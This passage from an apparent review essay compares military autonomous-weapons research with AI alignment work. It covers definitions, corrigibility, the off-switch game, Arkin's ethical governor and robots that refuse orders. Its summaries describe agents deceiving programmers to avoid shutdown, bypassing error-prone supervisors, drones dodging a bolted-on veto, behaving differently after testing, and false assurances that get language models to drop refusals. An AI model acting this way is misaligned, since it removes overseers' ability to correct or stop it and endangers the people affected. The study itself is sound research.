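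The comparison would suit a lecture on alignment, but Russell's main argument against the weapons was that they would be weapons of mass destruction. He expected them to become so small and cheap that a shipping container could hold a million, and one person could send them all to kill at once because nobody would have to supervise each one. He came to think that both sides had paid too much attention to whether the weapons hit the right targets. The mass-destruction argument assumes that the weapons do what their owner wants, while alignment researchers worry about machines that do not. Even the most prominent person to cross over was therefore making an argument that did not depend on alignment.

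Elsewhere, Russell connected the two subjects. *Stuart Russell Publishes Articles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021) appeared on the website of CHAI, his alignment center, and lists an article he wrote with Anthony Aguirre, Emilia Javorsky and Max Tegmark, a physicist who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. In late 2019 Tegmark invited AI researchers, military experts, arms-control specialists and diplomats to his house in Boston, including opponents and supporters of autonomous weapons. After a discussion that seemed to be making no progress, they considered a compromise that would ban only small weapons designed to kill people, by setting a minimum weight and explosive payload. Their precedent was an 1868 declaration that banned exploding ammunition below 400 grams.

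Other people and organizations also work in both fields. Michael Horowitz helped survey machine-learning researchers about military work before he joined the Pentagon. RAND studies both defense and AGI. Trager, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, responded to Russell in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*. He argued that the major powers would not give up such important technology, so he proposed limiting the spread of autonomous weapons instead of banning them. His proposal, like Russell's argument, is about arms control.

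If separate institutions explain the gap, people who share a committee, an employer or a funder should begin to read and cite each other's work. After a joint project, their papers should cite the other field more than their earlier papers did. The evidence so far is mixed. Richard Mallah helped lead both IEEE committees but did not bring their literatures together. Van Diggelen and colleagues cited Russell and Bostrom, though there is no sign that they had worked with alignment researchers.

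The 2025 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues seems a better example of contact that worked. Three of its authors had helped write the 2024 position paper on AI-powered weapons, and Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College joined them for this one. They cite Horowitz and Scharre on autonomous weapons, as well as research on whether language models would escalate a conflict. They also compare meaningful human control, appropriate human judgment and concern about future AGI as three competing approaches to military AI, and find all three too vague to apply. But people who invite a military strategist to write with them are probably already interested in military strategy, so their reading may have led to the collaboration rather than resulted from it.

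### Different words for the same problems

Benjamin Zeskind, an Army lawyer who had advised the 75th Ranger Regiment, recognized his own work in a popular book on AI alignment. His review, *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem* (2025), appeared on the Lieber Institute's law-of-war blog at West Point. Christian's book barely mentions weapons. It describes how hard it is to get AI to do what people want when they cannot state it completely. Zeskind connects this problem with commander's intent, the guidance soldiers are supposed to use to interpret every tactical decision.

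One of Christian's examples is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a player has to do many things right before scoring. A learning program that pressed buttons at random scored nothing, so it never learned what to do. Its designers could add a smaller reward, perhaps for staying alive, but then the program might stay in a safe place and collect that reward forever. Alignment researchers would call this specification gaming. Zeskind used the example to argue that people still need to supervise autonomous weapons. A drone trained with a bonus for survival could similarly circle at a safe distance and never attack.

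Other defense writers have come close to alignment without using its terms. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) proposes building commander's intent into the algorithm in advance, instead of having the machine pause for a person's decision at some crucial point. It argues that a person who must decide quickly gets only a few options, all of them selected by the machine. Much of the proposal could appear in an alignment paper if "commander" were changed to "user".

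If the gap is mainly one of vocabulary, there should be many rediscoveries. The two fields' descriptions of the same failure should match once someone removes the specialist terms, and the group that wrote later should turn out to have spent effort on something the other already knew. Closing the gap would require someone to translate between the fields. Introducing researchers to each other would not be enough, because they could sit in the same meeting without noticing that they had the same problem.

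Zeskind's review also shows how much a translation can lose. He describes training as developers turning knobs to correct a model's errors, and he worries about who turns them. In a modern neural network, an algorithm calculates the adjustments, usually to millions or billions of numbers at a time. People influence the result mainly through the data and objective they choose and the feedback they give. Zeskind is right that someone's judgment enters the system, but a reader who relied on his account would look for it in the adjustments instead of in those choices and feedback.

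The translation is also incomplete in the other direction. A commander's intent may change daily, and a single sentence in a phone call may be enough to change it. The law also requires commanders to judge whether expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Zeskind notes that governments have avoided the word "proportionality" in treaties because it might suggest a precise comparison, and that the United States has avoided committing to specific criteria in order to keep its flexibility. An alignment researcher might consider an objective unfinished when a military lawyer would consider it deliberately open.

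Some differences in wording also serve a purpose. Russell told a UK Parliament committee that Britain used a much stricter definition of "autonomous weapon" than other countries did. He could see no other way to understand its promise never to develop such weapons. Explaining terms can clear up a misunderstanding, but it can't make a government give up a definition it finds useful.

The two fields may also disagree on substance, as AI ethics and AI safety do. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) finds that those two groups often talk past each other, but that they also have a root disagreement about how likely AI is to escape control. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* similarly traces much of the dispute to differing views of how capable AI can become rather than to moral values. In 2017, the JASON scientists understood the term AGI well but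 doubted the forecast, so clearer definitions would not have persuaded them to favor more investment in it.

### Where the explanations disagree

| | Different problems | Separate institutions | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the parallels real? | Few are | Perhaps, but few people have been in a position to check | Most are |
| Does contact lead to citation? | Rarely, because the other field's work seldom helps | Yes | Only if someone translates |
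| Does the gap cost anything? | Very little | Any useful ideas that fail to get through | Repeated work, and perhaps repeated accidents |

A game-playing program that stands still resembles a drone that never attacks, but many failures with different causes look alike, so the resemblance does not settle whether the parallel is real. Researchers would have better evidence if the same change, such as a different reward, fixed both. They would also have to explain cases in which a remedy worked in one field and failed in the other.

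The effect of contact is harder to test because most people who cross between the fields choose to. Following people whom circumstances pushed together would be more informative. Some alignment researchers are in this position because the military's adoption of general-purpose models has made weapons policy a practical concern for them, although they never sought it out. If contact matters, their later papers should cite more defense research than papers by similar colleagues elsewhere.

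Whether the gap is worth closing depends partly on what closing it would require. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want AI researchers to help write the rules for military AI, but they also want universities to keep civilian research separate from military staff, money and equipment. They fear that closer ties would bring secrecy, limits on publication and pressure on young scientists to do classified work. Separation can also have a small scientific benefit, provided someone eventually compares the two groups' results. If groups that have not read each other's work reach the same conclusion from different evidence, their agreement supports that conclusion more strongly than if one had learned it from the other.

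## The same words with different meanings

Defense and alignment researchers use several of the same words with different meanings, including "autonomy", "control", "safety", "assurance" and, more recently, "alignment". These words are riskier than unfamiliar terms such as "corrigibility", because a reader may assume the familiar meaning instead of looking them up.

In *A Glossary for Discussion of Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Jordan, Day and Ingram (2017) tried to sort out some of this vocabulary for the IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design project, which had covered weapons and general AI in separate chapters. To make the project's language "consistent and aligned", they gave each discipline its own column of definitions, but many of the cells contain only the words "We welcome recommendations!" The glossary has no entry for "assurance" or "alignment".

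### Four words that both fields use

In the Pentagon's directive, autonomy means only that a weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention. Computer scientists tend to use the word more broadly. Jordan and colleagues quote Nicholas Jennings, for whom autonomous agents have "control both over their internal state and over their own behavior". *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and judged autonomy to be one of the main reasons researchers worry about alignment. It treats autonomy as a matter of degree, increasing with an agent's intelligence and the range of things it can do.

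Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and attacks enemy radars, arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, as Tan points out. An alignment researcher who reads about a "fully autonomous weapon" may instead picture a machine that makes plans. Yet a language model could spend a week planning an air campaign without making any weapon autonomous, as long as an officer selected every target. The glossary's computing column even includes "norm-autonomy", which an agent has if it can violate a norm, whereas the Pentagon wants its autonomous weapons to stay within their limits.

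"Control" causes a different misunderstanding. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, a paper on AI and the law of war, defines meaningful human control as people making "knowledgeable and deliberate choices" about lethal force, with enough time and information to judge. In alignment research, control often means security. The DeepMind plan's monitoring and access controls, for example, treat the model as an untrusted insider. The monitor may be another AI system, and people may look only when it raises an alarm. A military lawyer who hears that a company has strong controls on its model might wrongly conclude that people approve what it does. The glossary doesn't resolve this, because its policy column illustrates "control" with workplace rules on fume hoods and ventilation.

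The two fields are closer on "safety". The Department of Defense requires people who use these weapons to follow "weapon system safety rules", which it lists separately from the law of war and the rules of engagement. These rules cover mishaps that might cause "unintended death or injury", occupational illness, or damage to property and the environment. Amodei and colleagues, quoted in the glossary under "safety", were also concerned with accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from machine learning systems". Both definitions depend on what people intended, so a missile strike that kills its intended target is not an accident under either one.

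AI developers also call a model safe when it is hard to misuse, and one way to achieve this is to train it to refuse harmful requests. An officer who wants a model that doesn't malfunction may ask for a safe one and receive a model that refuses to help plan a strike.

"Assurance" has at least three meanings. Browne and Bailey use it for evidence from testing that a system "will perform its intended function reliably". In the DeepMind scheme that Ward recommended to safety engineers, it meant monitoring and controlling a system in operation. A June 2026 presidential memorandum on military and intelligence AI added another meaning. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a government technology reseller, assurance requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", with a guarantee that no vendor can disable or modify a fielded system without federal knowledge and approval.

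An alignment researcher would probably welcome the first requirement and could easily assume it was the only one. The guarantee about vendors might interfere with assurance in the sense DeepMind's researchers used. A developer that found a dangerous flaw in a model the military was already using would need permission before correcting the model or switching it off.

### "Alignment" as a test of military readiness

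The US military rates new technology on a scale from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (system proven in real operations). Browne and Bailey think this scale suits hardware better than AI. A model can reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They therefore want the military to field a system only after it meets a minimum standard on their five criteria: alignment, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness.

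In some writing on defense autonomy, an aligned system is one that keeps to the goals and limits "set by human commanders". A loitering munition, for example, must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires and must not "creatively" look for targets outside its authorization.

Browne and Bailey's proposal keeps much of the usual meaning of "alignment". They want a system that does what people intend even in complex or novel situations, and they warn that it might pursue an unintended goal. They also accept that complete assurance of alignment is arguably impossible, and that heavy constraints might make a system less effective.

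But Browne and Bailey want systems to be aligned with commanders, whereas alignment researchers usually mean developers and users. This makes little difference for a purpose-built drone. The company that trained a general-purpose model, however, may have its own rules about what the model should refuse, and a model that followed those rules against a commander's lawful instructions would arguably fail Browne and Bailey's test of alignment. They also count hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with apparent confidence, as an alignment problem. Under the DeepMind plan, a false statement that the model did not know to be harmful would be a mistake rather than misalignment.

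The biggest change is in how a system passes. Browne and Bailey adopt the aim of alignment research, but they suggest that a system could pass if extensive testing shows no violation of certain constraints. Alignment researchers worry that such evidence is weak for capable AI, which might behave well during testing and differently afterward, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. That worry does not apply to a camera that recognizes tanks, which can't plan to deceive its testers. But the proposal also covers decision aids that suggest tactics, and developers increasingly build such tools on general-purpose models. Browne and Bailey mention that future software might scan decision logs for signs that a system has departed from its objective, which would be closer to what alignment researchers want.

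### Different words for similar things

Other concepts have a different name in each field. The table pairs the nearest equivalents.

| Defense term | Alignment term | What is lost in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's intent | Intended objective | A commander can change the intent in a phone call and expects subordinates to fill its gaps. An objective used in training stays fixed until someone retrains the system. |
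| Unintended engagement | Misaligned behavior | An unintended engagement is a use of force, whatever caused it. Misaligned behavior depends on what the system is pursuing, and it may not have hurt anyone yet. |
| Operational testing | Model evaluation | Military testers try the whole weapon with its operators, in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. Evaluators often test a model without its eventual users, but they may check whether it behaves differently when it seems to be under observation. |
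| Validation | Checking for specification gaming | Validation can reveal that a specification was wrong. The term does not imply that a more capable learner is more likely to exploit the error. |

The second pair is the easiest to confuse. Suppose the enemy paints a bus so that the Army's hypothetical loitering drone mistakes it for an air-defense vehicle and destroys it. This is an unintended engagement, but the drone pursued the objective its designers gave it. A far more capable system might have learned to seek something its commanders did not want while still following every order. Counting unintended engagements would not reveal that misalignment.

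The last pair, verification and validation, comes from ordinary engineering. Jordan and colleagues quote US rules in which verification means showing that "specified requirements have been fulfilled" and design validation means showing that the specifications themselves "conform with user needs and intended uses". Krakovna and colleagues' robot arm, which flipped the red block over to raise its bottom face, would pass verification and fail validation. The directive requires both for autonomous weapons, so military testers already had words for the difference between satisfying a specification and achieving its purpose.

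### Twelve definitions of an autonomous weapon

Translation between the fields is harder because they have not both settled their own terms. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) found 12 official definitions published between 2012 and 2020 by ten countries, NATO and the ICRC. Seven of them conflict on whether the Army's hypothetical drone, which chooses its own target vehicle within an area a soldier has marked, is an autonomous weapon.

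| Definition | What it requires | Does it cover the drone? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2012 | The weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention | Yes |
| ICRC, 2016 | The weapon can select and attack targets without human intervention | Yes |
| Netherlands, 2017 | The weapon does this using preset criteria, and nobody can stop an attack after launch | Only if the drone has no abort button |
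| Germany, 2020 | The weapon completely excludes people from decisions about its use | No, because a soldier chose the box |
| France, 2016 | The weapon has no human supervision and no link at all to the chain of command | Probably not |
| China, 2018 | Among other things, the weapon kills indiscriminately, cannot be terminated, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations | No |
| United Kingdom, 2016 | The weapon understands and applies its commander's intent | No |

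Countries that define autonomous weapons narrowly can oppose them without giving up much. France says in its definition that such weapons do not exist yet. Taddeo and Blanchard quote the campaign group Article 36, which said that Britain's promise not to develop autonomous weapons "could appear progressive without actually applying any constraint". Britain later adopted NATO's broader definition of an autonomous system without withdrawing its own.

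The 2016 British definition is the closest to alignment research. It requires an autonomous weapon to have a precise understanding of "what a commander intends to do and perhaps more importantly why", and to act on that understanding. This is roughly what alignment researchers are trying to achieve, so the definition includes a solution to the alignment problem. A weapon that selected its own targets but misunderstood its commander would not count as autonomous, although it would be more dangerous than one that understood.

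Taddeo and Blanchard object that definitions like this distract from weapons that already exist. They also criticize the French definition for treating autonomy as the absence of human control, since a weapon can be autonomous and still under control. Only the French and Chinese definitions mention learning. Taddeo and Blanchard think the others should too, because learning makes a weapon harder to predict, harder to review legally and harder to hold anyone responsible for. They add a thirteenth definition, which they intend as neutral. It covers weapons that change their internal state to reach a goal without another agent's direct intervention, whether or not they also learn.

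Heather Roff, who sat on the 2016 IEEE weapons committee, pointed out that "select" in the US definition may or may not include detecting the target. If it doesn't, a reader could assume that a person detects the target and overlook the ethical problems of leaving detection to a machine.

Michael Horowitz told reporters, including Breaking Defense, that the Pentagon updated its directive in 2023 partly to create a common understanding of it inside and outside the department. More than three years later, Tan still found that "autonomous weapons" had no settled meaning. In one example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a specific formation of tanks, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones are then allowed to hunt the tanks one at a time. If they are not, a weapon that was semi-autonomous at launch could become autonomous in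 flight because the tanks scattered.

A weapon's category can also depend on its orders. Tan describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone. The company has marketed them with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack, which puts the operator in the loop. The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, and Tan wanted the update to settle cases like these.

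Alignment researchers also define "value alignment" inconsistently. McKinlay and colleagues call the definitions "diverse and often shallow". Some researchers mean coordinating the objective functions of people and machines, others state only a broad goal, and one group means choosing between norms. Several papers give no definition.

### Machine ethics and AI alignment

Outsiders have similar trouble with machine ethics and AI alignment, two fields that look much more alike. *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, a 2025 position paper by Vishwanath and Slavkovik, describes both as very difficult to navigate for people who do not work in them. Writers often use the two names interchangeably, although the fields have different goals. Machine ethicists try to build moral theories into machines, for example by expressing Kant's duties in formal logic. Alignment researchers try to make AI behave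 as people intend. They tend to rely on human feedback, or on principles that people with different values could all accept, because people disagree about moral theories.

Vishwanath and Slavkovik wrote the paper to clear up this confusion, but they use "alignment" in two ways themselves. In the abstract, it means making AI behave as humans intend. In their table comparing the fields, it means following shared human values. These definitions conflict whenever someone intends something that most people would condemn, as when a commander wants to terrorize a town. A military lawyer looking to the paper for a definition would need to know which of the two applied.

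They also recount a dispute over Delphi, a model that predicts the moral judgments of people in the United States. Its creators said they relied on John Rawls's philosophy, but critics replied that they had left out what Rawls meant by justice. As with "alignment" in the readiness criteria, a reader who recognized Rawls's name could easily assume that the creators had adopted his full idea of justice.

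The comparison with defense is limited. People confuse machine ethics with alignment because the two share methods and much literature, and some papers claim to belong to both. Hardly anyone confuses a Pentagon directive with an alignment paper, and the greater risk is that readers see no connection between them.

### What a keyword search misses

Researchers who don't know another field usually start with a search. McKinlay and colleagues searched the Scopus database for papers on value alignment and human preferences up to November 2023, and found 734. They limited the search to papers tagged as computer science because "value alignment" has unrelated meanings in engineering and mathematics. This limit was sensible, but it would also exclude a law journal's article on commander's intent, even if the article used the search terms.

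Screening left 128 papers, and checking their reference lists added 44 more. About a quarter of the final 172 came from these lists rather than from the search. The search may have missed some of the 44 for other reasons, such as the computer science filter, but a quarter is a large share for a field whose authors mostly use the same terms.

In a smaller test across fields, a search for "alignment" in the titles, abstracts and author keywords of four papers finds McKinlay and colleagues' review and the paper by Vishwanath and Slavkovik. It understandably misses Taddeo and Blanchard's comparison of weapon definitions, but it also misses Browne and Bailey's paper, the military paper that borrows most directly from alignment research. Alignment is the first of that paper's five criteria, but the word appears only in the main text. A search for "weapon" finds only Taddeo and Blanchard's paper,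 so it misses Browne and Bailey's too.

A search for "autonomous" finds both Taddeo and Blanchard's paper, which is about weapons, and McKinlay and colleagues' paper, which is mostly about software agents. In a full database, the same search would return thousands of papers, and a researcher from either field would have to read many of them to find the few relevant ones.

Vocabulary can therefore explain why researchers who have never heard of the other field fail to find it, and it can help explain why the gap has lasted. Within a field, people make up for a poor search by following references, as McKinlay and colleagues did. Defense papers and alignment papers rarely cite each other, so researchers who miss a paper from the other field in their search are likely to keep missing it.

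Differences in vocabulary explain much less about the citations of people who already knew the other field's terms. Van Diggelen and colleagues wrote about value alignment by name, and the two IEEE committees shared a chair. None of them needed a database to find the other field, so a better glossary would not have changed what they chose to cite.

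## Machines that can be stopped and machines that refuse

Two ideas look like good candidates for independent rediscovery, in which a second group reaches the same finding without citing the first. They are that people must be able to stop or take over an autonomous machine, and that the machine should sometimes refuse an order. Roboticists with military funding had published on both by 2009, before alignment researchers took them up in their own terms.

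### Handing over control

In 2009 Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, a human-factors specialist at Ohio State University, proposed replacements for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. Asimov's fictional robots must not harm people, must obey them and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Murphy and Woods thought these laws made the wrong party responsible, since a court would treat a robot as a product and look for whoever had built it or failed to stop it. Their first law therefore bars people from deploying a robot unless they and the robot together meet the highest standards of safety and ethics. Their second law requires robots to respond to people as their roles demand. Their third says a robot should have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided it can also pass control smoothly to someone else.

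In a 2009 press release, *Want responsible robotics?*, Woods gave the example of a robot approaching a ledge. The robot should stop at the edge by itself, because an operator watching through a camera with a time delay may react too late. Murphy and Woods compared relying on such an operator to making an astronaut ask mission control for permission to duck. But an operator with a good reason to send the robot over the edge must be able to take control.

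Murphy and Woods worried about "bumpy" transfers, in which a person who has only been watching suddenly gets control during an emergency. Human-factors researchers had studied this problem in aircraft for decades, and Murphy and Woods thought designers had an ethical obligation to use that research. But they also thought the person should not always have the final say. When there is very little time to react, an airliner's software may prevent the pilot from overriding the commands that keep the aircraft within safe limits.

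The main objection to the third law is that it offers no remedy when a robot has a reason to keep control. Murphy and Woods attribute bad transfers to designers who are overconfident, save money on sensors or build poor interfaces. The law also doesn't specify how smooth a transfer has to be, so a tester would have to decide how many seconds it may take.

### The shutdown problem

Alignment researchers started with the machine's reasons for acting. In October 2014, MIRI's *New paper* announced corrigibility as "a new problem area". *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) set four requirements. First, a corrigible system must accept correction and shutdown. Second, it must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. Third, it should repair its safety measures if they break, or at least report the damage. Fourth, it must preserve people's ability to correct it, even when it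 modifies itself or builds other systems.

Russell's example of a robot that fetches coffee illustrates the difficulty. An agent usually can't achieve its goal after it has been shut down, so almost any goal gives it a reason to prevent shutdown.

Designers could reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but Soares and colleagues proved that a badly chosen reward creates new problems. In one example, the agent's uninterrupted work is worth 10 points and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can deceive them into not pressing it, but loses 1 point by doing so. If shutting down is worth 2 points, the agent gets 6 on average if it doesn't interfere and 9 if it deceives them, so it deceives them. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent does best by alarming them into pressing the button. At exactly 10, it gains nothing by influencing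 their choice.

A real agent's prospects change as it works, so Soares and colleagues examined a formula that keeps the two values equal throughout. The formula fails in two ways. First, an agent that is indifferent to its button is also indifferent to whether the button keeps working. Second, if the agent writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site, it will not make even a tiny sacrifice to ensure that the machinery obeys a shutdown command.

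In the other failure, the agent arranges for its own button to be pressed. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, an average of 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. No matter who or what presses the button, the formula gives the agent the score it would expect in the cases without a press. With the arm in place, those are only the cases where the coin lands heads. The agent builds the arm because doing so raises its expected score to 10.

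Nothing in the paper met all the requirements. Soares and colleagues also rejected adding penalties for resistance, because they wanted a system with no reason to resist. They compared such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling unit to counteract the heater. Eight years later, in *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) were still working on how to define the idea.

### The off-switch game

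*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed making the machine unsure of what people want. Co-author Stuart Russell had spoken about autonomous weapons at the UN the year before. In the game, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, bypassing its human supervisor; switch itself off; or tell the supervisor its plan and wait, and the supervisor then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the supervisor but does not know for certain whether the action is good or bad for them.

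Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average, and switching off yields 0. A perfect supervisor would allow the action if it was good and stop it if it was bad, so waiting yields 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot therefore gains 2 points by leaving its off switch alone and waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off if the supervisor is rational. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way, because the supervisor's decision gives it useful information.

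Real supervisors make mistakes, and it matters which kind.

| Supervisor | Value of waiting | When waiting beats acting at once (7) |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 9 | Always |
| Errs at rate *e* in both directions | 9 − 11*e* | If *e* is below 2/11, about 18% |
| Only stops good actions, at rate *r* | 9 − 9*r* | If *r* is below 2/9, about 22% |
| Only approves bad actions, at rate *b* | 9 − 2*b* | If *b* is below 1 |

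The supervisor in the second row approves a share 1 − *e* of good actions and a share *e* of bad ones. Waiting then yields 9(1 − *e*) − 2*e*, or 9 − 11*e*. If the error rate *e* is above about 18%, a robot that cares only about the person's interests should bypass the person.

A robot gains nothing by waiting for approval from a supervisor who approves everything. Its payoff is 7, the same as if it acted alone, and the off switch protects nobody. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads supervisors to approve too readily. A robot can therefore be entirely willing to be stopped and still be dangerous, so the error rates that human-factors researchers have measured are important to the theory.

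A supervisor also adds less when the robot is more confident. If the chance that the action is good rises from 0.9 to 0.99, acting at once yields 9.7 and waiting for a perfect supervisor yields 9.9. That advantage disappears if the supervisor wrongly stops 2% of good actions and allows 2% of bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has a clear task and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

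Their own model of human error is more optimistic than the table, because it assumes that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. A soldier with one second to judge a shot could easily make more mistakes when the stakes are high. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and works out what the robot would do for any pattern of human error.

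Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would be useless. The main objection to the approach is that learning can remove the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the supervisor is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

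Soares and colleagues had already raised a related problem. An agent may be unsure what people want but quite sure how to find out. Suppose its programmers tell it to maximize people's internal satisfaction, whatever that requires. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist when the programmers try to stop it from drugging people. Alignment researchers call one version of this the problem of fully updated deference. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which studies an off-switch game whose players lack full information, cites an article on the problem.

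### What a military stop command assumes

The military assumes that a machine will obey any stop command it receives. The Pentagon directive's rule on ending engagements and its "governable" principle treat stopping as a function that engineers can build and test. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot decides whether the switch will work.

The military assumption is sound for the Army's imagined loitering drone, which compares the shapes of vehicles and can't reason about its own abort button. Soares and colleagues would agree, since they call it straightforward to make simple agents shut down. They think the problem begins when an agent can consider disabling its shutdown code or manipulating its programmers.

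The game leaves out much of what can go wrong with a stop command in war. The robot's message always reaches the supervisor in time, the reply always gets through, and nobody else can send one. An enemy can jam the link or forge the command, so a weapon that obeyed every stop signal would be easy to defeat. Murphy and Woods dealt with part of this problem by letting robots ignore a hacker, or ask for a superior's confirmation when an order exceeded the speaker's authority. They also complained that robots still did not routinely return home after losing their signal.

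The game also gives switching off a fixed value of zero, but a drone carrying explosives that cuts its motor falls on whatever is below. Soares and colleagues noticed a similar problem in their building site example, where stopping the machinery at once might endanger people nearby. They left open what a safe shutdown would be, but engineers have to decide this for every machine they field.

Corrigibility is therefore a different idea from smooth transfer, not a rediscovery of it. Murphy and Woods wanted the person to be ready to take over, while Soares and colleagues wanted the machine to give up control, and a system could easily achieve one without the other. The off-switch game comes closer to Murphy and Woods. Its conclusion that a robot should sometimes keep control from someone who judges badly resembles their point about the airline pilot, published seven years earlier. The game adds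 a reason based on the robot's incentives and a way to calculate the threshold for keeping control.

Neither alignment paper cites Murphy and Woods, and none of the eight references in *Corrigibility* or the 13 in *The Off-Switch Game* is to human-factors research. Murphy and Woods, however, knew of at least one alignment organization. In 2009 they mentioned that the Singularity Institute had set up a website called "Three Laws Unsafe" to counter public expectations about Asimov's laws. Three of the four people who wrote *Corrigibility* worked at that institute, by then renamed.

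### A veto before firing

Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" is a component that can block an armed robot from firing. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. With funding from the US Army, Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built a prototype for a simulated drone and described it in 2009.

1. Software turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted zone or near a cultural landmark.
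2. The governor retrieves the rules in force. Those from the laws of war are in a long-term memory, and changing them requires special "two-key" permission. The rules of engagement for the mission are in a short-term memory.
3. It checks the prohibitions. If the attack would break even one, the governor blocks it.
4. It checks the obligations. At least one rule must require an attack on this target, because the absence of a prohibition is not enough.
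5. It searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to others. If the harm would still be too great for the target's military importance, it blocks the attack.
6. If the attack passes every check, the governor lets it proceed. Otherwise, it tells the operator and the planning software which rule stood in the way.

In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its permitted zone. Its control software proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, although people in the taxi might have died. Arkin and colleagues used hypothetical weapon data, so the tests show that the logic works but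 don't show how many civilians it would save.

The main objection is that the governor can apply a rule only to what the sensors recognize. Arkin and colleagues call accurate recognition in the fog of war a major assumption of their research. In the farmyard strike, a rule against killing medics would have made no difference, because the drone's software would never have identified the medics.

Soares and colleagues' toaster suggests another objection. Arkin and colleagues describe the governor as largely a "bolt-on component", and in their tests it restrains control software that tries to attack every enemy it identifies. This separation matters little in the prototype, because the control software does not look for ways around the veto. But a drone that learned from rewards for completed attacks might find an angle of approach from which its sensors missed the cemetery, and so avoid the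 veto. Arkin and colleagues expected that a fielded system would probably have ethical limits in its control software as well.

Alignment researchers had a good chance to come across this work. An earlier paper by Arkin on governing lethal robots appeared in the same proceedings as Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (AGI Conference, *AGI-08 Papers*, 2008). Both *Corrigibility* and *The Off-Switch Game* cite Omohundro's paper for the claim that capable systems tend to protect themselves, but neither cites Arkin.

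The omission is a pity, because Arkin held nearly the opposite view. He argued that robots don't need to preserve themselves and can therefore put civilians' lives above their own existence, which soldiers find hard to do. He and Omohundro could both be right about different machines. A robot has no fear of death, but one that plans far enough ahead may still protect itself because it can't finish the mission if it is destroyed.

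Arkin's ideas may have had trouble reaching even the Defense Department, which paid for them. He told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers who hand in a project to the department "get little or no feedback".

### Robots that decline orders

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, extended refusal from firing a weapon to orders of any kind. Their robot checks five conditions before it accepts an order:

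- It knows how to do the task.
- It is physically able to do it.
- It can do it now, given its other goals.
- Its role obliges it to obey this person.
- Doing it would not violate any norm.

Arkin's governor deals mainly with the last of these.

In Briggs and Scheutz's demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot at the edge of a table to walk forward. The robot's sonar detected no support ahead, so it declined and explained why. When the person repeated the order, it objected that walking was unsafe. After the person promised to catch it and gave the order again, it walked. The scenario is almost the same as Woods's ledge example, but Briggs and Scheutz cite Arkin, not Murphy and Woods.

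The robot normally adopts a goal if its role obliges it to, unless a rule permits it to decline. It may decline if there is a risk of harm to anyone, including itself. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* points out that this reverses Asimov's order, because the robot puts its own safety before obedience.

The main objection is that the robot accepted the person's promise to catch it without any way to check whether the person could, or intended to. Anyone whose orders it accepted could therefore have made it walk off the table by lying. People use similar false assurances to get language models to drop their refusals.

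*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, a later review of this work by Briggs, Williams, Scheutz and a colleague, describes experiments in which a robot protested when someone told it to knock down a tower of cans it had just built. The robot gave in after three repeated requests, but roughly a third to a half of the participants ended the task before then. The experiments show that a robot's refusal can change what people do, but they didn't test whether a robot can tell when to refuse, because an experimenter was secretly controlling it.

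Researchers in this line of work built on each other. In Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, Briggs answered a question about illegal military orders by crediting Arkin with much of the initial research. The review, which had Army and Air Force funding, cites Arkin as well as Murphy and Woods. It also cites a 2015 paper on research priorities for safe AI by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, but not *Corrigibility* or *The Off-Switch Game*.

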